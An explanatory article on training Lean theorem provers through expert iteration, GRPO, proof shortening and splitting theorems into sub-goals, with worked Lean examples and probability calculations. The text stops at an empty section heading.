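# Training language-model theorem provers on their own verified proofs and sub-goals

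## Lean, Mathlib and how language models write proofs

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, where a program can check every step. Most recent provers use one called Lean. Because the check is automatic, developers can let a model attempt many thousands of theorems, train it on the proofs that pass, and repeat, a process called expert iteration. When a theorem is too hard to prove directly, the model can split it into smaller claims, whose proofs also become training data. Researchers still disagree about how much new mathematical ability this process produces. It is also unclear how much of that ability would carry over to work outside Mathlib, the single library of definitions and theorems on which almost all of the training relies.

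### A theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check them. Here is a small theorem with its complete proof.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem twice_product_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by
    exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith [h]
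```

The line that begins with `theorem` holds the formal statement: for any two real numbers a and b, twice their product is at most the sum of their squares. Everything after the first `by` is the proof. At that point Lean displays a goal, which consists of the claim still to prove and the facts available for proving it:

```lean
a b : ℝ
⊢ 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2
```

The proof then proceeds by tactics, which are commands that either close the current goal or replace it with other, hopefully easier, goals. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, calls these new goals sub-goals. For instance, the tactic `apply And.intro` replaces the goal "p and q" with two sub-goals, p and q. The proof is complete when no goals remain. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a tree with goals as nodes and tactics as edges.

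The tactic `have` states an intermediate claim, which creates a new sub-goal. Here the claim, labelled `h`, is that (a − b)² is not negative. The next line closes the sub-goal with `sq_nonneg`, a library theorem that squares of real numbers are never negative. The rest of the proof can then use `h`. The last tactic, `nlinarith`, tries to derive one inequality from others by arithmetic. It succeeds because (a − b)² expands to a² − 2ab + b², and moving the middle term to the other side of the inequality gives the theorem.

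An author who knows the plan of a proof but not its details can leave a gap:

```lean
theorem twice_product_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by
    sorry
  nlinarith [h]
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and Lean confirms that the theorem would follow if `h` were true. A proof outline that states its sub-goals and leaves their proofs as `sorry` is called a sketch. A sketch is not yet a proof, because `sorry` invokes an axiom from which any statement follows. But it splits one hard problem into several that a prover can work on separately.

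### What the kernel checks, and what it cannot

Each tactic builds part of a proof term, a full derivation in Lean's underlying logic. A small program called the kernel checks the finished term, so users don't have to trust the tactics. According to The Lean Language Reference, the worst a faulty tactic can do is produce a confusing error message. The same check applies to proofs written by a language model, so a fluent but wrong argument does not compile and does not enter the training data as a success.

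Lean's editor shows a tick beside a theorem even when it depends on an earlier theorem that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom behind a result. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, another chapter of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommend a tool named comparator for them. Comparator takes the statement from a trusted file, confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that statement under the same definitions, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels.

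None of these tools can tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers is a common source of error. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b, although a reader who has ordinary subtraction in mind would call the theorem false. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype tool that flags suspicious subtractions. A misformalisation, meaning a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the original problem, can make a prover's task trivial or impossible.

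### What Mathlib supplies

Without its first line, the example above would not be a valid statement, because Lean by itself has no real numbers. Mathlib defines them and also provides the theorem `sq_nonneg` and the tactic `nlinarith`. Volunteers began the library in 2017 and still run it as an open-source project. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reported 140,000 lines of code, and Baanen and colleagues counted 1.9 million by August 2025. In August 2026, Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) reported that the library had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors.

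Mathlib is deliberately a single library. Its maintainers want any part of mathematics to be usable with any other, so they insist on one compatible set of definitions, and a human reviewer has to approve each contribution. Anyone who poses a problem in Lean has a strong reason to use Mathlib's definitions, because otherwise they would have to define groups, limits or polynomials from scratch, reprove their basic properties, and give up the library's automation. The training data are another reason to use these definitions, since Mathlib is the largest body of human-written Lean proofs and most other mathematical projects in Lean import it.

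Few test sets are built on other definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) cites one, VeriSoftBench, which has 500 proof tasks from 23 code repositories with their own definitions.

A prover thus learns Mathlib's theorem names, the form in which the library states theorems, and conventions such as the one about subtraction. Some of this knowledge goes out of date because contributors often rename theorems. The old name stops working after some months, so a name that a model memorised in training may be gone by the time the model uses it.

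### Few proofs, many statements

Language models train on trillions of words, so 1.9 million lines is very little text by comparison. People write formal proofs slowly because they have to spell out steps that a textbook would leave to the reader, and often have to build the background theory first. Rothgang gives the example of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about the convergence of Fourier series. To formalise a generalisation of it, 28 contributors worked from a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical prose and wrote between 35,000 and 40,000 lines of new Lean code. Other proof assistants also have large libraries (Isabelle's main archive holds 4.8 million lines), but they use different languages and definitions.

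AI systems have started to increase the supply of formal proofs, though not of human-written ones. Rothgang's list of notable AI formalisations includes the odd order theorem, a famously long proof in group theory, and an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti now builds on Mathlib.

Mathematics in natural language is far easier to find. Yang and colleagues mention one collection of 860,000 school and competition problems with solutions, made for the NuminaMath model. Autoformalisation translates such material into formal statements by machine. Given the sentence "twice the product of two real numbers is at most the sum of their squares", a translation model should produce the `theorem` line of the example, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

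Translating a problem into Lean produces a statement without a proof. The original solution may well be correct, but it is in English or Chinese, so the kernel cannot check it. The statement is still enough for a prover that learns from its own successes, because the prover can attempt a proof and the kernel can check the attempt. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-Prover's developers created its training data by translating competition problems, filtering the translations, and having a model search for proofs that Lean would accept. The filtering matters because Lean can confirm only that a translated statement is well formed. A statement that compiles, and even one that has a proof, may not mean the same thing as the original problem.

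### How provers write

A whole-proof prover reads the statement and writes a complete proof before Lean checks anything. If the third of forty lines contains an error, the attempt fails. The method is simple, though, and developers can run many attempts in parallel. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover as representative systems. The category is not strict, since the second version of Goedel-Prover can also read the error messages for a failed proof and write a corrected one.

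A step-level prover proposes one tactic at a time and sees what Lean makes of it. The documentation of LeanInteract, a tool that connects other programs to Lean, contains a minimal case. The theorem is that if n = 5 then n = 5. The program sends the tactic `intro h`, which moves the assumption into the list of available facts under the name `h`, and Lean returns the remaining goal:

```lean
n : Nat
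h : n = 5
⊢ n = 5
```

The model would then propose the next tactic for this goal. Since several tactics may look plausible at each point, step-level provers usually use a search program to decide which branch of the search tree to extend. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used by programs that play Go. This method gives more attempts to the branches that look promising.

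In an agentic prover, the model decides when to call Lean, when to search the library and when to change its approach. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes one that submits one lemma, or auxiliary theorem, at a time and stores those that Lean accepts, so the model does not have to rewrite the whole proof after each error. It stops when Lean has verified the final theorem or when it reaches its limit on turns or text.

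An agentic prover can be a general-purpose model in a simple harness, meaning a set of tools, a context and a control loop. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built provers this way in *h1*. The model edits a Lean file and receives errors and open goals after every edit. After a failed submission, the loop condenses what happened into notes for the next round. Systems that combine several models or stages are harder to classify. *daVinci-Prover* puts them, including Seed-Prover 1.5, in a separate "orchestrated" group, but notes that they rely on a capable agentic prover at the core.

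### Keeping score

Developers usually report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. If a single sample proves a given theorem with probability p, and the samples are independent, then at least one of k samples proves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take a made-up test of four theorems:

| Theorem | Chance of success with 1 sample | Chance of at least one success in 32 |
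|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | over 99.9% |
| B | 5% | 81% |
| C | 0.1% | 3% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 14% (pass@1) | 46% (pass@32) |

Suppose training makes theorem B as easy as theorem A. Pass@1 rises from 14% to 25%, while pass@32 rises only from 46% to 51%, because the model would probably have proved B within 32 samples anyway. The model still cannot prove theorem D at any k. A gain in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from theorems that the model could already prove with enough tries, so it matters which k a developer reports.

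What counts as one sample also matters. A whole-proof prover's sample is one piece of text, while an agentic prover's can take days of work. Among the successful single attempts of Moalla and colleagues, the longest by time took 95 hours of activity and the longest by length produced 7,124 lines of proof. They also point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect may include 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one by AxProverBase 50 rounds of work, though the developers of both systems report their results as pass@1. For this reason, *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, keeps its agentic results separate from its pass@32 results.

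A few test sets recur in the literature. miniF2F has 488 formal statements, mostly from school competitions, half of which are reserved for testing. ProofNet has 371 items from undergraduate mathematics, each with a formal statement and a natural-language statement and proof. The current Lean version of PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America. FATE-H has 100 problems in graduate-level abstract and commutative algebra, and FATE-X has another 100 in the same field at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

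The strongest systems of 2026 solve nearly every problem in miniF2F and PutnamBench. Seed-Prover had already solved all but one of miniF2F's 244 test problems in 2025, and Moalla and colleagues' best run on PutnamBench missed two problems. They leave miniF2F out of their evaluation and use PutnamBench mainly to measure how efficiently a system finds its proofs.

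## Training a prover on its own verified proofs

The model proves Theorem C in the table above about once in a thousand samples. Once Lean accepts such a proof, the model can train on it, which makes similar proofs more likely. Expert iteration relies on this effect and needs only enough human proofs to get the model started.

### The loop

Polu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, described the procedure in detail for Lean. Their base model had already learned from human proofs in Mathlib, since a model that never produces a correct proof has no successes to learn from. In outline, the loop runs as follows:

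1. Collect a pool of formal statements, which do not need to have proofs.
2. Use the current model to attempt each statement one or more times.
3. Check the attempts with Lean and discard those that fail.
4. Add the new proofs to the human proofs and to the successes of earlier rounds, and remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and include the statements that no attempt has proved so far.

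Polu and colleagues found that they had to remove duplicates across all rounds, not just within each one, to keep the process stable. Otherwise, easy theorems would take up more and more of the training set, because the model proves them again in every round. They also started each fine-tuning from the original base model rather than the latest one, and made a single pass over the data.

Step 6 allows the model to progress. Each round should add a few proofs of slightly harder theorems, and training on those proofs may enable the model to prove even harder ones. This depends on the pool having statements at many levels of difficulty, with no large gaps between them.

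### Likelihood and reward

Step 5 is ordinary supervised learning. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the proof y when given the statement x. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the log-likelihood of the verified proofs:

L = Σ log p(y | x), summed over all pairs of a statement x and a verified proof y in the training set.

A failed attempt does not appear in the sum, so it has no influence.

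Reinforcement learning works without a stored set of proofs. The model attempts a statement and receives a reward r(x, y), which is 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. Training then maximises the expected reward:

J = the average of r(x, y) over statements x from the pool and attempts y sampled from the current model.

For a single statement, the expected reward is the probability P that one attempt succeeds, so J is the model's pass@1 on the pool.

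The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. The gradient of log P is the average gradient of log p(y | x) over the correct proofs the model would produce. Fine-tuning on one freshly sampled correct proof per theorem therefore follows the gradient of log P on average, while reinforcement learning follows that gradient multiplied by P. If the model proves one theorem half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, fine-tuning on one proof of each gives them equal weight. Plain reinforcement learning gives the first theorem 500 times the weight of the second, because proofs of the second so rarely turn up among the samples. Expert iteration has just as much trouble finding a proof of the second theorem, but once it has one, it can train on it in every later round.

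### One success in a thousand attempts

That second theorem has the same odds of being proved on each attempt as theorem C, so 32 attempts produce a proof only about 3% of the time. With 8,192 attempts, the chance of a proof is 1 − 0.999^8192, or more than 99.9%.

A developer can also train the prover with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and scores each against the rest. The score, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Unlike fine-tuning on successful proofs, GRPO also trains on failed attempts.

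If one attempt out of 32 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is √31/32, or about 0.174. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, which is about +5.6, and each failure gets −0.031/0.174, about −0.18. The same calculation for other groups gives this table:

| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
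| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | none to score |

When all 32 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) For the theorem in the example, all 32 attempts fail in 97% of groups. The 8,192 attempts make 256 groups, and on average only about eight of them contain a success. A theorem that the model proves 999 times in 1,000 wastes just as many groups, because all 32 attempts succeed in 97% of them.

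In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) modified the GRPO formula. They subtracted the mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, and they left out attempts with zero advantage. Under that rule, a lone success among 32 attempts would score +0.97, about twice the +0.5 of a success in an evenly split group. With the division, the ratio is more than five to one. Standard GRPO therefore puts more weight on rare successes, though it cannot help when every attempt fails.

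Developers therefore filter problems by difficulty, keeping theorems that the current model proves some of the time and removing those it always or never proves. Gu and colleagues started with 518,000 small theorems and discarded the ones that an automatic tactic could prove, which left 307,000. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) generated synthetic theorems for one experiment but used them only in the initial fine-tuning, because the model soon proved all of them.

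Filtering out the hardest theorems is riskier. A theorem that the prover cannot prove now may be suitable for training three rounds later, so a developer who measures difficulty once and deletes the failures loses theorems needed for later rounds. A developer also cannot tell from 32 failed attempts whether a theorem is difficult or is false because it was misformalised. Another option is to split an unproved theorem into sub-goals and train on those, as the next section describes.

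### From GPT-f to continuous training

GPT-f, a step-level prover from OpenAI, used an early version of the loop. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built the prover for Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is substitution and whose library has about 38,000 proofs. They pretrained their largest models on web text and mathematics. The prover kept a list of open goals. It proposed 32 steps for the most promising goal and repeated this up to 128 times per search.

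In each round, Polu and Sutskever ran the prover on the training theorems and retrained it on the original proofs plus the ones it had found. They also trained it to predict whether a goal was provable. They took the labels for this from the goals visited in the searches, including unresolved ones, and used the predictions to guide the next round of searches.

Most of the 700-million-parameter model's gain from retraining came from learning to predict provability. Retraining on its own proofs alone raised its success rate on held-out validation theorems from 42.6% to 43.2% in two rounds. Adding the provability predictions raised it to 47.2%. A smaller model benefited more from the proofs alone, improving from 34.8% to 38.3%, or to 40.7% with the predictions. Pre-training on text and mathematics had contributed more to the larger model's ability than this retraining did, raising its success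 rate from 31.6% to 42.6%. A final run with more search proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system.

Overfitting to the training theorems usually did little harm to a model's results on new theorems, but Polu and Sutskever found that it badly damaged the loop of sampling proofs and retraining on them. They suspected that an overconfident model explores less, which narrows the data for the next round. Sampling for each round also took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

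In work first released in 2022, Polu and colleagues moved the method to Lean and tested whether the training justified the compute it used. They ran the loop on about 25,000 Mathlib theorems, with one search per theorem in each round. Over eight further rounds, pass@1 on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, and pass@64 rose from 72.0% to 75.8%. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

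Polu and colleagues compared expert iteration with using all the compute for more searches with the first model, without retraining. Expert iteration did better, and its advantage grew with the amount of compute. The comparison at equal compute was partly an estimate, because they fitted a curve to the results of the search-only run and shifted it to account for the extra compute that expert iteration had used.

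Their experiment with synthetic inequalities is easier to interpret. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to a depth of 0 to 6, and the model received human proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. At depth 6, repeated search without retraining solved none of the 800 problems. Expert iteration solved only six, but the model had started with no proofs at that depth and learned from its own proofs of shallower problems.

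For competition mathematics, Polu and colleagues wrote 327 formal statements by hand. The loop solved 100 of them, which they took as a sign of gaps in the statements' range of difficulty. On the miniF2F test set, pass@64 rose from 33.6% to 35.2% after the Mathlib loop and to 36.6% after a loop that added the inequalities and the competition problems. They thought the main limitation was the model's inability to chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. They also pointed out that a prover facing a theorem far too hard for it has no obvious way to produce an easier one, whereas game-playing programs always have an opponent of their own strength.

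HyperTree Proof Search, developed mainly at Meta, runs proof search and training at the same time rather than in separate rounds. Many copies of the prover search for proofs while other machines train the model on the results, and the copies regularly load the newest version. The search is similar to Monte Carlo tree search, but it accounts for tactics that create several sub-goals, all of which the prover must close. A critic estimates the chance of proving each goal, and the search multiplies the estimates for sibling goals to judge the tactic that created them.

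Lample and colleagues compared this online training with expert iteration and with a fixed model that did not learn. The more often the provers loaded a new model, the faster they improved and the higher they finished. On Metamath's validation theorems, the fixed model levelled off at 66%, while the online system passed 74% after seven days with the same number of attempts. A larger run reached 82.6%, but the validation theorems were in the practice pool (without their proofs), and the figure counts any theorem proved at least once during the run. The larger run also raised pass@32 from 61.2% to 72.4% on test theorems outside the pool.

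In Lean, one day of this training used 230 GPU-days and gave a pass@64 of 38.9% on the miniF2F test set. Lample and colleagues estimated that the model from Polu and colleagues, which had scored 36.6%, used 2,000 GPU-days. Their model already scored 35.3% before any online training, which explains some of the difference in compute.

### Learning from failed attempts

Basic expert iteration discards most of what it generates. But a failed attempt comes with error messages, and if the same prover has also found a correct proof of the theorem, pairing the failed attempt and its errors with that proof gives an example of a repair.

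Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, built training data from such pairs. The model is given the failed proof with Lean's error messages inserted at the lines where the errors occurred, and learns to write an analysis of the errors followed by the correct proof. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, wrote the analyses for the first round. The prover then went through expert iteration, repeatedly trying to repair its latest failed attempt, and every successful repair became new training data. At test time, it could either start a new proof or repair any earlier failure.

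The researchers expected this to work because different proofs often fail in the same way. In their sample of a Kimina prover's failed proofs of miniF2F problems, three kinds of error message made up about half of all errors. A model that learns to fix one instance might therefore be able to fix many others.

With 256 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 41 of 660 PutnamBench problems when it wrote every proof from scratch. After the repair training, and with a learned component choosing which attempt to continue, it solved 110. A control model trained on about twice as many examples, all of them the prover's direct solutions, solved 44. Li and colleagues switched off Goedel-Prover-V2's own repair mode for the baseline of 41. They list its result with that mode on as 86 problems in 184 attempts, which is a stronger baseline.

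Further tests with 64 attempts separate the effect of the training from the effect of simply allowing repairs:

| Goedel-Prover-V2 | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| New proofs only | 32 |
| Repairs allowed, no extra training | 46 |
| Repairs allowed, after fine-tuning on the first repair examples | 47 |
| Repairs allowed, after expert iteration on repairs | 63 |

Nearly half of the improvement required no training, and almost all of the rest came from expert iteration. Training on the first repair examples, which included Claude's analyses, let the prover solve just one more problem. The improvement also varied by test set. Expert iteration lowered the score on ProofNet from 26.4% to 23.7% and made almost no difference on miniF2F, probably because the prover already solved most of those problems directly. Li and colleagues use a simple model to show that repair helps only when revising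 a failed attempt is more likely to produce a proof than starting over.

The training barely helped with some errors. Failures of `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, made up a quarter of the errors in the training data for Goedel-Prover-V2, yet the trained model fixed fewer than one in a thousand of these failures on hard miniF2F problems. They often occur because the inequality does not follow from the available facts, in which case a local edit will not help.

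### Learning from shorter proofs

A reward of 1 or 0 does not favor short proofs over long ones. Seed-Prover's proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long, according to Gu and colleagues. Long proofs are hard to read and slow to check, and they may be poor training data.

Several early systems favoured short proofs. GPT-f found 23 proofs shorter than the ones in Metamath's library, and the library's maintainers adopted them. Polu and colleagues guided their search towards goals that seemed to have short proofs, and the average length of the proofs found for Mathlib's training theorems fell from 4.8 to 4.0 steps. Lample and colleagues found that training only on the shortest proof their system had found of each theorem, rather than on all the proofs, raised pass@8 from 57.4% to 68.6% on Metamath's validation theorems and from 54.8% to 57.4% on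 the test theorems.

ProofOptimizer is a separate model that only shortens proofs. Gu and colleagues trained it with the same loop, adding a condition on length. In each round the model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, Lean checked them, and the shortest correct version became the starting point for the next round. The training data included a pair of proofs only if the new one was at least 20% shorter. The final model, applied repeatedly, cut the length of Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench.

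The same paper offers a direct comparison of expert iteration and reinforcement learning, since both started from the model after its second round. The figures are average reductions in length, for a single attempt and for the best of 32:

| | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
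| With a third round | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| With reinforcement learning instead | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning greatly increased the success rate for a single attempt, but it raised the success rate within 32 attempts little or not at all, and lowered it on PutnamBench. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety among the samples. The pattern resembles distribution sharpening, in which training raises the probability of outputs the model could already produce but adds no new ones.

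To test whether shortened proofs are better training data, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on original proofs and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems. The model trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used only one base model, but the result agrees with what Lample and colleagues found earlier.

*LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) produces training data with a conventional program instead of a language model. The program replaces tactics with shorter ones and deletes unused steps. It produced 33,402 verified edits and recorded 65,596 replacements that had failed at the same places. A model trained on these records to pick the working replacement from a list was right every time, but so was a rule that always picked the last item. The program had tried replacements in a fixed order and stopped at the first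 success, so the successful one always came last. After Bourigault changed the program to test every replacement, a trained model chose the best one in 70.1% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the strongest untrained model.

Lean had checked every edit in the first data set, and all were correct. The flaw was in how the search had selected and ordered the examples, which Lean does not check. Expert iteration also trains on data from a search, so it can have the same kind of error.

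The edits had some value as training data. Before fine-tuning on 7,708 pairs of original and shortened proofs, a prover shortened 19 PutnamBench proofs by 2.8%; afterward, it shortened them by 5.5%. But the program itself, run repeatedly until it found nothing more to change, shortened the same proofs by 16.1%. Bourigault also tried one round of expert iteration, in which a trained editor learned from 372 of its own new edits that Lean had accepted. Its success rate on held-out edits fell from 74.9% to 72.9%, and to 70.7% when the new data included only edits that followed the original program's rules. The experiment was small and tested editing rather than proving, but the model got worse even though every new training example was correct.

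## Splitting a theorem into sub-goals and training on the pieces

Expert iteration and GRPO get no training signal from a theorem that the prover never proves, but the theorem can still yield training data if a model splits it into claims that the prover can prove.

### A worked example

Let x be a real number with x² = x + 1. Then x⁶ = 8x + 5, and the following sketch gets there by way of the third, fourth and fifth powers of x:

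```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sixth_power (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) : x ^ 6 = 8 * x + 5 := by
  have h3 : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1 := by
    sorry
  have h4 : x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2 := by
    sorry
  have h5 : x ^ 5 = 5 * x + 3 := by
    sorry
  linear_combination x * h5 + 5 * h
```

The tactic `linear_combination` adds up the given multiples of known equations and checks by algebra that the goal follows. In the last line, multiplying `h5` by x gives x⁶ = 5x² + 3x, and multiplying `h` by 5 gives 5x² = 5x + 5. Adding these gives x⁶ = 8x + 5. Lean accepts this step, so the theorem holds if the three claims above it do.

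The next task is to turn each claim into a theorem of its own. One way is to keep the earlier claims as premises. Here are the three pieces, already with proofs that a prover might find:

```lean
theorem step3 (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1 := by
  linear_combination (x + 1) * h

theorem step4 (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) (h3 : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1) :
    x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2 := by
  linear_combination x * h3 + 2 * h

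theorem step5 (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) (h3 : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1)
    (h4 : x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2) : x ^ 5 = 5 * x + 3 := by
  linear_combination x * h4 + 3 * h
```

In *DreamProver* (2026), a language model does this extraction. It is instructed to write one theorem for each `sorry`, with the relevant earlier sub-goals as hypotheses, and not to change any conclusion. A proof of an altered conclusion might not fill the original gap.

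The other way is to leave the earlier claims out. `step3` stays as it is, and the other two become:

```lean
theorem step4_alone (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) : x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2 := by
  linear_combination (x ^ 2 + x + 2) * h

theorem step5_alone (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) : x ^ 5 = 5 * x + 3 := by
  linear_combination (x ^ 3 + x ^ 2 + 2 * x + 3) * h
```

These theorems assume less, so they are easier to reuse but harder to prove. For `step5_alone`, the prover has to find a cubic multiplier, while `step5` needs only x and 3.

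A false premise can also add a vacuous theorem to the training set. Suppose the sketch had wrongly claimed that x⁴ = 3x + 3. The prover could never prove `step4`, but `step5` would become trivial, because its premises would contradict each other and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lean would accept the proof of `step5`, even though no number satisfies its premises.

Once the prover has proved all the pieces, a program puts the proofs back into the sketch:

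```lean
theorem sixth_power (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 1) : x ^ 6 = 8 * x + 5 := by
  have h3 : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1 := by
    linear_combination (x + 1) * h
  have h4 : x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2 := by
    linear_combination x * h3 + 2 * h
  have h5 : x ^ 5 = 5 * x + 3 := by
    linear_combination x * h4 + 3 * h
  linear_combination x * h5 + 5 * h
```

Lean then rechecks the whole file, and `#print axioms` no longer lists the axiom behind `sorry`. This check is necessary even if every piece passed separately, because extraction may have changed a type or added an assumption that the original theorem lacks.

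A strong prover could skip the sketch and prove the theorem in one line by multiplying `h` by x⁴ + x³ + 2x² + 3x + 5, though that multiplier is harder to guess than any of the steps above.

### How many attempts splitting saves

Suppose a theorem needs five sub-goals and the prover proves each independently with probability 0.25. An attempt at the whole theorem must prove all five, so it succeeds with probability 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

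If a prover has a 1 in 4 chance of proving each of a theorem's five pieces on a single attempt, and it attempts each piece 32 times, it misses a given piece with probability 0.75³², or about 0.0001. It therefore proves all five with probability (1 − 0.0001)⁵, or about 99.95%. If it instead spends the same 160 attempts on the whole theorem, with a 1 in 1,024 chance each time, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁶⁰, or about 14%.

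Splitting helps because the prover keeps each piece it has proved while it works on the rest. If each of five pieces has a one-in-four chance of success per attempt, proving them one at a time takes about 20 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 for the whole theorem at once. In general, n pieces with success chance p take about n/p attempts, and the whole takes 1/pⁿ. Attempts at a piece are also shorter.

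### When a split does not help

The calculation assumes a good sketch, which Lean cannot guarantee. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), which introduced the prover POETRY, gives the example of a sketch that proves a + b = b + a by first claiming that a = b. The sketch compiles because the theorem follows from the claim, but the claim is false for most numbers, so every attempt to prove it will be wasted.

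Random testing can catch many such claims. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) trains a prover that verifies computer programs in Lean. Before the prover works on a split, a tool tests each lemma on random inputs, and the system discards the whole split if the tool finds a counterexample. This would eliminate a = b almost at once, but claims with rare counterexamples can get through.

A split into true sub-goals can also be useless if one of them is as hard as the theorem. Suppose four of five sub-goals are trivial, and the prover succeeds on the fifth, as on the theorem itself, once in 1,024 attempts. With 32 attempts per sub-goal, it finishes the proof about 3% of the time. If it spent all 160 attempts on the theorem directly, it would succeed about 14% of the time.

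Li, Yang and colleagues therefore score each split by how much simpler its lemmas are than the theorem. They count the logical and program operators in a statement G and call the total d(G). For lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ, the score is

S = v · max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T · log Σ exp(d(Lᵢ)/T).

Here v is 1 if the lemmas provably imply the theorem and pass the random tests, and 0 otherwise. D is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' operator counts, and T sets the amount of smoothing. In the paper's example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. With little smoothing, D is close to 8, so the score is about 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. A split that restates the theorem as its only lemma scores 0. The operator count measures how complex a statement is, which is only a rough guide to how hard it is to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is hard to prove but has a very short statement.

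Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A success rate of 0.25 could mean that the prover proves each sub-goal in a quarter of its attempts, or that it always proves a quarter of the sub-goals and never proves the rest. In the second case, the chance of proving five sub-goals stays at 1 in 1,024 no matter how many attempts it makes at each. Real provers are probably somewhere in between, so the benefit of splitting is smaller than calculated.

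Pieces can also depend on each other logically. To prove that some whole number is both greater than 10 and less than 12, a prover cannot use 15 for the first condition and 2 for the second. The sketch has to specify the number before it splits the conditions into separate sub-goals.

### What developers do with the pieces

The sub-goals can serve as easier practice problems. Each one joins the pool of statements to prove, and a proof of any of them is a valid training example even if the original theorem remains unproved. The sub-goals also help fill the gaps in difficulty that Polu and colleagues found in their hand-written competition problems.

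If the prover proves every piece, the developer also gets a complete proof of the hard theorem. In the calculation above, the model would have found such a proof only once in 1,024 direct attempts. Fine-tuning on the complete proof makes the model more likely to write the whole proof without help. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) combines sketches by a general-purpose model with a curriculum of sub-goals, as a later section describes.

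A developer can also train the model that does the splitting, for example by fine-tuning it on sketches that led to complete proofs. But a good sketch may fail because the prover is weak, and if only complete proofs earn a reward, the sketching model gets no credit for it. Some developers therefore judge sketches before the pieces are proved. Li, Yang and colleagues use their score for this, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* uses a pass-or-fail reward that requires at least three lemmas.

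### Harvesting goals from failed proofs

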